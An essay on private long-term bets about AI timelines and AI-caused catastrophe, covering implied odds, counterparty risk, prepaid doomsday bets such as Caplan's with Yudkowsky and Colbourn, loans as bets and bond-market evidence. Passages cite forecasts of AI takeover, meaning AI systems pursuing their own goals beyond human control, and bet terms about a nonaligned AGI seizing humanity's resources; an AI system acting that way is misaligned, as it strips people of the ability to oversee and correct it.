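# Long-term bets on AI timelines and catastrophe: why they are hard to enforce and how bettors handle trust

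## What these bets are and where they can fail

A long-term bet on AI is a private agreement in which two people who disagree about AI's future promise money to whoever turns out to be right. The bettors are mostly economists, philosophers, AI researchers and members of online communities that discuss AI risk. They bet on when AI will be able to do most human mental work, how it will affect the economy, and whether it will kill everyone. Stakes range from about a hundred dollars to tens of thousands, and the bets last from two to twenty years. There is usually no bookmaker, so each bettor depends on the other to remember the bet years later, agree about what happened, and pay.

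### Stakes, odds and implied probability

A bettor's stake is the amount they lose if they are wrong. The counterparty is the person on the other side, and the odds are the ratio between the two stakes. Suppose Ana stakes $1 against Ben's $4 that some event will happen by the end of 2030. Ben pays Ana $4 if it happens, and Ana pays Ben $1 if it doesn't. If the event has probability *p*, Ana's average gain in dollars is 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1, which is zero when *p* is 20%. This break-even probability is called the bet's implied probability. For anyone who stakes *a* to win *b*, it is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

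Ana should want this bet if she thinks the event is more than 20% likely, and Ben should want it if he thinks it is less likely than that. If Ana puts the probability at 40% and Ben puts it at 5%, she expects to gain a dollar on average and he expects to gain 75 cents. Both therefore have reason to accept the bet, though their estimates can't both be right.

A forum post, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, applies the same calculation to a real bet. Remmelt pays Marcus $5,000 if the AI market has not crashed by the end of 2026, and Marcus pays Remmelt $25,000 if it has. The implied probability of a crash is 5/30, or 16.67%.

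The odds a bettor offers can understate their confidence, because people haggle. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Resorting constantly to bets can be bad for optics*, one commenter described offering to bet £10,000 at even odds that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had committed fraud. Somebody replied that the commenter had sounded more confident than that. The commenter was, and would have gone to perhaps 50 to 1, which implies a probability of about 98%, but saw no reason to open with fair odds. The offer showed only that the commenter thought fraud was more likely than not.

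The arithmetic also assumes that the loser will pay. If Ana thinks there is one chance in four that Ben will not pay, his $4 is worth only $3 to her on average, and the probability at which she breaks even rises from 20% to 25%. The chance that the other side will not pay is called counterparty risk. The economist Scott Sumner points out in a 2024 Econlib post that it works against honest people in particular. Sumner knows that he would pay if he lost but cannot know that a stranger would, so any bet between them starts out favoring the stranger.

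### Timeline bets and catastrophe bets

A timeline bet is about when AI will reach a stated ability or have a stated economic effect. The ability is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do, though definitions differ from bet to bet. Other bets concern economic effects, such as the one between the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill on economic growth. Both sides of a timeline bet expect to be alive when it is settled, so the loser can pay the winner as in an ordinary bet.

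A catastrophe bet concerns whether AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable disaster, by a set date. The pessimist expects the catastrophe and the optimist doesn't. If Ana's bet were on human extinction, it would no longer make sense for her, because she would pay a dollar if she lost but couldn't collect Ben's $4 if she won, since they would both be dead. Setting *b* to zero in the formula gives an implied probability of 100%, so even a pessimist who is 99% sure of extinction should turn the bet down.

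The standard fix is to reverse the order of payment. "The optimist prepays the pessimist," as the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) puts it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world still exists on the agreed date. Ana, the pessimist, can then spend the money before the catastrophe she expects. But Ben must wait years for repayment from someone who expects never to have to make it, so a catastrophe bet is still the harder kind to settle.

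### Why bet on a belief at all

Much of the argument for betting on beliefs comes from a few economists at George Mason University, including Caplan. In 2012 the election forecaster Nate Silver, whose model gave Barack Obama a high probability of re-election, offered one of his critics a bet. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, called the offer inappropriate for a journalist. Alex Tabarrok answered in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs someone who knows the subject, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. Tabarrok also addressed the worry that a forecaster who bet on Obama would start rooting for him. A coin toss could decide which side Silver took, because he should accept either side of a modest bet at the odds his model implied, which were between 3 and 4 to 1.

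Testing whether a forecaster is indifferent between the two sides of a bet doesn't carry over to catastrophe bets. A forecaster who puts extinction at 10% should be indifferent at odds of 9 to 1, but without prepayment nobody would be, because the person betting on extinction can never collect.

Caplan is more interested in sorting serious thinkers from frivolous ones. In *The Silence of the Bets*, he argues that the frivolous vastly outnumber the serious, and that expecting people to bet would quiet the frivolous so that the serious could hear each other. In *What a Bet Shows*, he grants that the winner of a single bet may have been lucky, but he treats a long record as stronger evidence. By then he had won 14 bets out of 14.

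If each of Caplan's 14 bets had been a coin flip, he would have had about a 1 in 16,000 chance of winning them all. But Sumner looked through the bets and thought many were lopsided, with opponents who had taken foolish positions. If Caplan had a 90% chance of winning each bet, he would have had about a 23% chance of winning all 14. His record is good evidence that he can spot mispriced bets, which is a real skill but a narrower one than general foresight.

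The argument from records fails entirely for catastrophe bets. A pessimist can never build a winning record on extinction, because if anyone is alive to score the bet on its date, the optimist has won. An optimist who was right about the risk would have the same unbroken record of wins as one who was lucky.

A more modest argument for betting holds up better. Two people who want to bet have to agree on what they are betting about, and Tabarrok says in *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that this makes people more careful and precise, even when the sums are small. Jeff Kaufman's *Accepting Betting* (2013) describes a study in which researchers asked 795 people factual questions about politics, such as what share of the two-candidate vote Obama won in 2008. On that question Republicans answered 55.3% on average and Democrats 56.5%. The gap shrank when correct answers improved a person's chance of winning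 a $200 gift card, but the answers got no closer to the truth. Nobody in the study was betting against anyone, but having money at stake in a bet probably also makes people posture less without making them better informed.

Kaufman came to accept betting on substantive disagreements about the future. The Quaker guides he quotes condemn taking money without giving anything in return, and he decided that a useful prediction counts as giving something.

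### The case against

One complaint is that betting on claims is a traders' custom that enthusiasts want to impose on everybody else. Trading firms do work this way. In *The benefit of betting culture*, the trader Kris Abdelmessih recalls losing a lot of money as a junior by making claims that colleagues met with "put a number on it". If someone boasts that they can drive across town in 30 minutes, a colleague may bet that the trip will take longer, at a dollar a minute. People who bet all day look suspicious if they suddenly decline, but you learn almost nothing when a teacher or a novelist does.

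The traders' bet is also easier to enforce because the drive ends within the hour, a clock decides who won, and the two will be at work together the next day. Strangers who make a ten-year bet over the internet have none of these advantages.

Sumner, for example, has firm opinions but doesn't want to bet on them. Small winnings would not change his life, he would want to discuss a large stake with his wife, and he dreads having to get people to pay up. He says this doesn't make him a coward or a phony, and that seems right. Robin Hanson has long argued for betting, but his *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* lists several reasons why an offer to bet puts people off. It can look like picking a fight or like greed, and it appears to favor whoever has more money.

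Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Caplan's and Tabarrok's, feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replies in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it taxes thinking out loud only when the thinker then refuses to back down after constructive criticism. Cowen's other objection, from the 2013 exchange with Tabarrok, is harder to answer. He compared small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team, and said that whom people married, how much they spend and how they use their time show what they really think.

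A larger stake is better evidence of what a bettor believes, but it also gives the loser more reason not to pay. A reader of *The Silence of the Bets* doubted that a $1,000 bet by a highly paid academic was serious; presumably a $100,000 bet would be. A $100 bet between two public figures needs little enforcement, because neither wants to look like a cheat over so little money. Larger bets need some security, because a bet only works as Tabarrok's tax if the bettor expects to have to pay after losing.

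### Forecasts in late 2026

For years these bets had distant dates, but some forecasters now expect the decisive events before many of the bets fall due. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would choose AI alone over the best human research team in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A bettor who puts the chance at 35% breaks even on average by staking $1 to win $1.86, and one who puts it at 65% by staking $1 to win 54 cents.

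Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had assigned a probability of under 4% to AI speeding up progress by as much as the group now estimates. Forecasters can revise their views that quickly, but a bettor who signed in August is still held to the odds agreed then.

That same week, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human ratings, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He had joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He began by telling the audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and he called it "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In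 betting terms, those figures are even odds and 9 to 1 against.

Anyone who wanted to bet on them would have to define the event carefully. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and no human could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but some could survive, so a bet on takeover and a bet on extinction could have different winners. The best-known catastrophe bet, which Caplan made in 2017 with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about the end of the world. It comes due on January 1, 2030, about seven weeks after Christiano's three-year period ends.

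### Where a long bet can fail

The terms of that bet, which Caplan reproduces in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, cover inflation, an outside judge and heirs, but not what happens if Yudkowsky doesn't pay. A long bet can go wrong in at least six ways, and most are open to several at once.

- The winner cannot collect, because a pessimist who was right about extinction is dead and one who was right about a lesser disaster may have no use for money.
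- The loser will not pay, or has gone broke in the meantime and cannot.
- The courts may refuse to help: a commenter under the forum post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* had heard, from someone who had consulted a lawyer, that such a contract would not be enforceable.
- The stake loses its value, whether through inflation or because AI has made everyone so rich that a few thousand dollars no longer matter.
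- The wording fails, because something happens that the bettors did not foresee and each of them reads the terms as a win.
- One of the two dies or forgets, and the heirs may never have heard of the bet.

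## Paying the pessimist first

Suppose Ben, the optimist, pays Ana, the pessimist, $100 today, and she promises him $200 on January 1, 2030 if people are still around. If they are, she returns his $100 and adds $100 of her own. If humanity has died out, she never has to repay him. Each has staked $100, so the implied probability of extinction by that date is 50%, ignoring interest.

But Ben could have put his $100 into a government bond and had more than $100 by 2030, so part of Ana's extra $100 only makes up for the interest he gave up. People have argued since 2007 about how much of such a deal is a bet and how much is interest.

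### Ounces of gold and interest rates

Yudkowsky proposed an early version that year, after seeing another online poll on when the "Singularity" would come, roughly the point at which smarter-than-human AI transforms the world. He thought the poll was worthless. He thought a prediction market, where people trade contracts on an event and the price serves as a forecast, would be only slightly better, because nobody can collect from a market that no longer exists. He suggested betting instead on when the stakes themselves would become worthless.

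In Yudkowsky's example, one person thinks gold will lose all its value in April 2020 and another thinks this won't happen until 2030. The person with the later date pays the other an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. After that the payments reverse, at two ounces a year until 2030. If gold becomes worthless in 2020, the person who expected this has received ten ounces while gold still had value, and owes only worthless metal. If gold keeps its value until 2030, the other person has paid ten ounces and gets back twenty. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would settle on a date. If that date was around 2080, he would take as much of the free money as he dared.

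Hanson replied that bets like this would only reveal interest rates. An interest rate is the price of having something now instead of later, and it depends on how impatient people are and whether they expect borrowers to pay. Fear of an apocalypse affects the rate, but so do many other things, and their effects are very hard to separate. Another reader gave the example of an old hedonist who doesn't care about his heirs. He would gladly take the early ounces without any opinion about AI, because he expects to die before he has to pay them back.

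Yudkowsky first answered that traders who were thinking about the Singularity might arrive at a different interest rate from everyone else. But nobody could make them think about it, and they would instead think about whatever helped them predict the price. John_Maxwell notes beside a summary of the proposal in *Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries* that Yudkowsky eventually gave up the idea. In a 2012 forum discussion, *Betting on bad futures*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been too slow to change his mind and should have just said "Oops."

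Economists have since looked for signs of beliefs about AI in the market for US government bonds, and they have run into Hanson's problem. In theory, people who expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them have less reason to save, so either belief should raise interest rates. Greater uncertainty about the future should lower rates, because people save more as a precaution.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined how bond yields moved around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term bonds fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

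A simple model gives two possible explanations for this. After an average release, investors may have lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, where "extreme" covers both extinction and an economy so abundant that money stops mattering. Other explanations involve neither belief. AI profits may go to wealthy households that save a lot and buy safe bonds, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously but that the data can't settle which explanation is right. Since 30 dated events in one of the world's most heavily traded markets can't separate these causes, a single private bet can't either.

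### The uninsurance policy

In a 2012 Econlib post, the economist Garett Jones, also at George Mason, described a simpler arrangement that he called an "uninsurance policy." The pessimist collects a premium at once and pays out only if the disaster doesn't happen, whereas an ordinary insurer pays out only if it does. Jones's pessimists included people who expected the US government to default and people who expected a war with machines.

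In Jones's example, the pessimist receives $1 and owes money 12 years later. Jones thought repaying $2 (about 5.9% interest a year) should be plenty if the pessimist pledges collateral, and suggested perhaps $4 (about 12.2%) otherwise. If the optimist finds both offers equally attractive, the higher figure implies roughly an even chance that a pessimist without collateral won't pay. Jones saw the pessimist's "own trustworthiness", rather than the apocalypse, as the real barrier to getting rich from the bet.

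He also thought that people could write such policies up to the value of what they own. A reader objected that they could then sell everything and spend the proceeds before the end, or take on long-term debt. The writer Gwern agreed that debt would work and might be better, because people who mortgage their house get the money and still have somewhere to live until the apocalypse. In *Betting on bad futures*, a commenter concluded that people can bet on the world ending soon by taking out loans, and bet against it by making them.

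### Caplan's two bets

Yudkowsky made a prepaid bet of his own with Caplan in January 2017. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which Caplan published in full:

- Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for US consumer prices, unless "nonaligned" AI has ended the world before midnight GMT at the start of January 1, 2030. If the price index disappears or becomes unreliable, the two choose another or ask a third party.
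- Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. Minds that someone has uploaded to a computer don't count.
- Yudkowsky wins if there are no such humans and an AGI outside human control is using most of the resources that humanity could have had in space for things of little human value. An agreed third party decides unclear cases, mainly by looking at what has happened to those resources.
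- Caplan also wins if somebody who controls an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world. He doesn't win if somebody builds one, thinks it is a great idea and turns it loose.
- If people seem to be walking around as usual and nobody definitely knows of an AGI, the world hasn't ended. Neither man can argue that we live in a simulation or that a hidden AGI is fooling everyone.
- Caplan's heirs can collect if he dies. Yudkowsky's main heir has to pay if they inherit more than $200 from him.

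Under the clause about deliberate destruction, Caplan would win the bet but would be dead. He would have been happy to bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings in any of those cases.

Yudkowsky explained his reasons in a comment under the announcement. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Because Caplan kept winning his bets, Yudkowsky asked to bet him that the world would end, to "exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability" and his own tendency to lose. The terms required Caplan to mention this when he announced the bet. Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent a firm view about 2030, but said that when he was jokingly deciding what to ask for, survival until 2030 had felt like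 the most he could reasonably request.

For nine years, nobody else took the same bet with Caplan. Then Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports a pause in AI development, accepted Yudkowsky's terms with a larger stake. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn must pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, on January 1, 2030 if the world hasn't ended. Caplan (2026) announced the bet on April 21, 2026.

Caplan considers this a much better deal for himself than his bet with Yudkowsky, because he doubles his money in less than a third of the time. He adds that people who fear AI should think him even more likely to lose this bet, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

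### When it pays to prepay

One of Caplan's readers, Ted Sanders, wrote in 2017 that Caplan was really betting on three things: that both men or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it, that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would stay low, and that the world wouldn't end. He thought the bet's value depended mostly on whether anyone would remember and pay.

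All three go into the optimist's calculation. Say the optimist prepays *X* and the pessimist owes *R* after *T* years, with both sums in today's money. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, and *d* the chance that the pessimist doesn't pay even though the world has survived. The optimist receives *R* only if there is no catastrophe and the pessimist pays, so the repayment is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*R* on average. If the optimist could have earned a real return of *r* a year elsewhere, *X* would have grown to *X*(1 + *r*)ᵀ. The bet is worth making if

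(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*R* > *X*(1 + *r*)ᵀ.

If there is no risk of catastrophe or default, the two sides are equal when *r* is the *T*th root of *R*/*X*, minus 1. This value of *r* is the implied interest rate, the yearly rate at which the optimist's money grows if the pessimist pays. Both of Caplan's bets double his money, but over very different periods.

| | Yudkowsky (2017) | Colbourn (2026) |
|---|---|---|
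| Caplan pays now | $100 | $250 |
| Caplan is due in 2030, before inflation | $200 | $500 |
| Length | about 13 years | about 3.7 years |
| Implied real interest rate | 5.5% a year | 20.6% a year |
| Chance of repayment needed if *r* is 2% | 65% | 54% |
| Chance of repayment needed if *r* is 5% | 94% | 60% |

The chance of repayment in the last two rows is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), the chance that the world survives and the other bettor pays. If Caplan could otherwise earn 2% a year, he needs about a 65% chance of getting his money from Yudkowsky. If he expected to earn 5% from shares instead, he needs to be nearly certain of repayment. The bet with Colbourn leaves much more room for doubt about repayment. At a 2% return, someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% could accept a 40% chance that Colbourn would never pay.

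We can learn less from an optimist's payment than the formula implies, because the formula counts *X*(1 + *r*)ᵀ in full, as though he would get the benefit of the money whether or not the world ended. That is fair if he would otherwise have spent the money now, with *r* as the extra he wants for waiting. But if he would have left it invested until 2030, extinction would make both the investment and Yudkowsky's debt useless to him. The factor 1 − *p* then applies to both sides and cancels, leaving (1 − *d*)*R* > *X*(1 + *r*)ᵀ.

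An investor in that position should make the bet even if he thinks extinction is quite likely, as long as he trusts the pessimist to pay. Caplan clearly thinks AI extinction is absurd, but we know this because he says so, and his $100 adds little evidence. In 2017, he himself thought he was mainly betting that annual real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Ten years earlier, Hanson had made much the same point about Yudkowsky's gold.

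### The loan objection

Replying to the 2017 announcement, Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. In iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom*, a pessimist who gets $100 now and pays $200 in ten years has the same cash flows as someone who borrows $100 at 7.18% and defers all the interest to the end. Some lenders offer loans with one large payment at the end, usually secured by land.

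A bank loan at 6% would have been a better deal for Yudkowsky than his bet with Caplan, if he could have found a bank that would lend to him for 13 years at that rate. He would have owed the bank $213.29 on a $100 loan. He would owe Caplan $200 adjusted for inflation, which comes to about $259 if prices rise 2% a year. A commenter who compared the two in 2022 left out the inflation adjustment and concluded that it made almost no difference which he chose.

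Harsher terms would not fix this. The same commenter suggested that they would, since only a real pessimist would promise to repay ten times what he received, but then withdrew the suggestion. Let *q* be the pessimist's own probability of catastrophe. On average, he expects to repay (1 − *q*)*R* if he borrows from Caplan and (1 − *q*)*X*(1 + *b*)ᵀ if he borrows from a bank at interest rate *b*. The factor 1 − *q* cancels again when the two are compared. Somebody who is 90% sure of catastrophe and somebody who is 1% sure should both borrow from whoever charges less, so accepting Caplan's money shows nothing about how likely the borrower thinks catastrophe is. The commenter emailed Caplan about the problem, and Caplan reportedly replied that he knew all this and that these were the best odds he could get.

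Zach Stein-Perlman made the practical version of the argument in 2024, when Colbourn took €10,000 in an earlier prepaid bet with Vasco Grilo and promised to repay double, plus inflation, in less than four years. Colbourn wanted the money to go to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Stein-Perlman said that Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about 15,000 four years later, which would have been strictly better by Colbourn's own standards. In Stein-Perlman's view, four-year personal loans already provide a market for such a bet.

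Colbourn replied that banks won't lend to him. He has substantial assets but only a small, irregular rental income, and he had already tried and failed to get a mortgage. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, though the rate might rise above 15%. He also cared a lot about showing publicly how serious he was and getting people who dismissed the risk to put up money too.

Colbourn's point about banks is good, but it doesn't fully justify the terms. Over the length of his later bet with Caplan, a $250 loan would cost about $356 to repay at 10% interest and $419 at 15%, whereas he owes Caplan $500 plus inflation. A crypto lender, though, takes collateral and can sell it if prices fall, while Caplan has only Colbourn's word. A real rate of 20% is high, but it isn't outlandish for an unsecured loan to someone banks won't lend to.

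If the pessimist can't borrow elsewhere, his belief does affect whether he should take the bet, because he has to weigh *X* today against an expected (1 − *q*)*R* later. Someone who wants only 2% a year for waiting should take Yudkowsky's side of the 2017 bet if he puts the chance of catastrophe above about 35%, and Colbourn's side of the 2026 bet if he puts it above about 46%. Colbourn seems to meet that threshold, since in 2024 his median estimate for the date of extinction was a little after January 2028.

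But those thresholds depend on how badly someone wants the money. Someone willing to pay 10% a year in real terms to borrow should take Colbourn's side if they put the chance of catastrophe at 29% or more. Someone willing to pay 21% should take it even if they see no risk from AI. So Hanson's objection still applies to a pessimist who can't get a bank loan, though with less force.

### What a loan cannot show

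Unlike a mortgage, a prepaid bet states the disagreement, so both sides understand what it is about. As early as 2007, Yudkowsky would have felt uncomfortable taking out a loan on the expectation that the Singularity would come before the due date, unless the lender knew he expected this. Another reader disagreed, because a bank that privately forecast deflation wouldn't warn you before you signed a 30-year mortgage. Still, a lender who knows your reasons and lends anyway has taken the other side of an argument. Sumner, too, said the bet was fine if two prominent intellectuals were going on record so that people would pay attention.

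Colbourn had hoped to bet against someone outside his own circle, ideally someone who wanted AI development to go faster. Grilo, like Colbourn, belonged to the effective altruism community, which takes AI risk more seriously than most people do. Colbourn later found an opponent in Caplan, who thinks the idea of AI risk is ridiculous.

A bettor who wants public attention may accept terms that his beliefs alone wouldn't justify. Some commenters on the 2024 bet disliked it for this reason, arguing that it becomes harder to learn anything from the odds if people take financially bad bets to publicize a cause. I think they're right about the odds, but paying extra to be heard still shows some commitment. Colbourn's bet is decent evidence that he is sincere, though it's hard to infer from it whether he puts the risk at 30% or 90%.

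Failing to borrow might also be a signal. Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and in 2012 one of Jones's readers found it odd that survivalists weren't deep in debt. This is weak evidence against their sincerity, because someone who expects doom may have little use for extra money now, or may worry about repaying the debt if the world survives.

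Unlike a loan, a prepaid bet can also make repayment depend on an event that may never happen. A reader posting as "entirelyuseless" told Caplan about a 2008 bet with Yudkowsky. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. If no such AI ever appears, Yudkowsky keeps the $10.

Interest also explains little of the 100-to-1 ratio. Without interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if there is a 1% chance that such an AI arrives and humanity survives. If the money could have earned 2% a year for 30 years, the break-even probability rises only to 1.8%. The bet is therefore fairly specific evidence of whether the two men thought people could survive a misaligned superintelligence, though it was for only $10.

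Economists have tested an offer almost as lopsided on people who were certain of the date of Judgment Day. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, had announced that it would come on May 21, 2011. In the two weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum four weeks later, after the world was supposed to have ended (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012). They made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but don't claim to know when.

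Each participant saw 50 amounts between $1 and $500 and circled every one they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew one of the amounts from a bag. Participants who had circled it got a check for that amount, dated four weeks ahead, and the rest got a $5 check they could cash right away. Nobody could gain by misstating their preferences, because their answers determined only whether they received the drawn amount, not its size.

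The typical Adventist was willing to wait for $7. Of Camping's 23 followers, 22 turned down every amount below $500. If the followers were otherwise about as patient as the Adventists, they must have been at least 98.6% sure that the money would be worthless. The groups were small, and about half of those approached declined after reading the consent form, but the gap is so large that it is hard to explain by anything except belief.

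This study comes closer to answering Hanson than either of Caplan's bets does. The wait was only four weeks, the later payment was up to 100 times the earlier one, and the Adventists provided a comparison group for measuring ordinary impatience. There is no such group for Yudkowsky. Augenblick and colleagues also offered their own money on both dates, so they didn't have to trust a believer to pay, whereas Caplan depends on Yudkowsky for his $200.

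## What the money is worth to each side

Someone who sincerely expects extinction can still have good reasons to refuse a bet that looks fair. If Ana takes Ben's $100 today and owes him $200 in 2030, spending the money could leave her unable to repay him. If she instead sets it aside and adds $100 of her own, she has tied up $200 to receive $100. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in 2026 in reply to Caplan, Cowen and others, who were challenging people who fear AI to bet on it.

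### Spending or saving the prepayment

Interest helps a little. If Ana can earn 5% a year for four years, she needs to put aside only about $165 to have $200 at the end, including $65 of her own money. But she is still worse off than if she had refused the bet, because she gives up $65 of spending now, and in 2030 she either pays everything to Ben or is dead. This is true however likely she thinks extinction is. The bet benefits her only if she leaves some of the debt uncovered, which is what Ben has to worry about. Placing the stakes with a third party would have the same drawback for her.

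One solution is to spend the money and repay Ben from later earnings. A commenter suggested giving the pessimist a year after the deadline to earn what they owe. The extra year is hardly necessary for a debt the size of Yudkowsky's $200, since most people with a job could find the money. It helps only a little with larger debts. Someone who can save $5,000 a year could safely promise to repay $5,000 in that year, which on Caplan's terms means taking $2,500 at the start.

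The plan also assumes that people can still earn money. A pessimist who is wrong about extinction may be right that AI will take most jobs, and would then owe Ben money when it was hardest to earn. Ben should allow for this, even if Ana has a good salary today. The plan is risky for Ana too. In another discussion, a skeptic of borrowing against doomsday pointed out that a borrower could go bankrupt and spend the last two years before the end with nothing.

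Colbourn instead had Grilo's €10,000 go to PauseAI. A campaign against AI development can use money before a catastrophe but not after one. Suppose Ana thinks a dollar for the campaign today is worth $1.50 in her own pocket in 2030. Ben's $100 is then worth $150 to her, and she should accept if she thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 25%. If she thinks a campaign dollar is worth $3, she should accept even if she is certain that she will have to repay. Her decision may therefore depend more on her opinion of the campaign than on her forecast. Ben is no safer, because the campaign has spent his money and Ana still has to repay $200.

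### Kokotajlo's point of no return

For some pessimists, even money paid up front has little value. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, asked how he could usefully bet on his short timelines. He thought there was about a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, roughly the moment when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose their chance to influence it. Money would be worth almost nothing to him after that, so he had no reason to accept a bet that paid later, whatever the odds. A bet that paid him first would still be worse for him than a low-interest loan.

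He didn't need a loan either, because he had enough money to continue his research. He lacked knowledge of what needed doing and capable people to do it, and he doubted that he could buy much of either. When someone suggested buying shares in Google, he replied that he had done so a while ago, but it only got him more money.

Kokotajlo proposed trading effort instead. Capable people with longer timelines would act for five years as if his timelines were correct, and then he would act as if theirs were. This works like a prepaid bet because he receives the help first and returns it only if the world hasn't passed the point of no return. It would be even harder to enforce, because nobody can easily check whether a researcher is working as if AGI were decades away.

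His argument is convincing for someone with a salary and one overriding goal, but less so for someone with a mortgage and children. A person who only pretended to have short timelines could also give the same reasons for refusing every bet, so we learn very little about someone's actual beliefs from a refusal on these grounds.

### Odds that mix belief with need

Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring people's beliefs through the bets they would accept. He argued that if the stakes were small, it wouldn't matter that an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that small stakes are enough only if the event being bet on has no bearing on the bettor's wealth.

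Their fuller treatment, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, appeared in 1988, and Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld reprinted it in 1999. If every extra dollar is worth the same to a bettor, the odds reveal their true probability. But if a dollar's value depends on the bettor's wealth, and the event would change that wealth, the odds can differ from the true probability. This holds whether the researcher uses lotteries, promissory notes that pay if the event happens, or scoring rules that pay forecasters for accuracy.

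For small stakes the effect is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the probability that Ana assigns to an event. Let *v* be what a dollar is worth to her if it happens, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. She breaks even on a bet for the event when its implied probability is

*qv* / (*qv* + 1 − *q*).

If *v* is 1, this equals *q*. Suppose the event is AGI by the end of 2030, and that Ana puts its probability at 40% and Ben at 5%, as in the earlier example. The table gives the implied probability at which each would break even if they agreed about *v*.

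| Value of a dollar if AGI arrives | Ana (believes 40%) | Ben (believes 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| A quarter as much | 14.3% | 1.3% |
| The same | 40% | 5% |
| Three times as much | 66.7% | 13.6% |

If a dollar will be worth only a quarter as much to Ana if AGI arrives, she should refuse to bet her $1 against Ben's $4, even though she thinks AGI is twice as likely as those odds imply. She would have a 40% chance of winning $4 that is worth only $1 to her, and a 60% chance of losing a dollar at its full value.

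They could still bet at 30 to 1, and both would expect to gain. But those odds imply a 3.2% probability of AGI, which is lower than either bettor's estimate (5% and 40%). An outsider who assumed the odds reflected their beliefs would conclude that both thought AGI was nearly impossible.

Refusing one offer is therefore weak evidence that someone is insincere. Refusing every offer is more suspicious in a timeline bet, because anyone who would value the winnings should find some odds acceptable.

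*v* is hard to estimate for AGI. If AI makes nearly everything cheap, the winner may have little left to buy except a few status goods. But if AI replaces most workers and the income goes to whoever owns the machines, a dollar could be worth far more than today.

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, models an economy in which a household's wealth determines how much AI labor it will control. People compete to save before AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. Because everyone does this, nobody ends up with a larger share. A bettor who believed this model would badly want the winnings from a timeline bet, though the money might be less useful if it came after others had bought up the AI labor.

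Two people who both give AGI a 40% chance could therefore accept very different odds when betting on it. One who expects abundance might refuse to stake $1 for less than $6 in winnings, while one who expects a scramble for ownership might stake $2 to win $1.

### Betting on protective policies

Lermen's own solution was to bet on policies that would make survival more likely, or at least delay the danger. His examples included a US moratorium on data centers before 2030, with export controls, and a US-China agreement on frontier AI. Pessimists would bet that the policy will pass, because if it does, they expect to live long enough to enjoy the winnings. If it fails, they lose money they expected to have little time to spend.

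Suppose Ana thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing, and that money would be worth three times as much to her if it did. By the formula above, she should pay up to 25 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it passes. A trader who also puts the chance at 10% but has no opinion about extinction should be willing to sell her one for 15 cents. Both can expect to gain even though they agree about the moratorium's chances. This is the main attraction of Lermen's idea, since Ana doesn't need to find an optimist to trade with.

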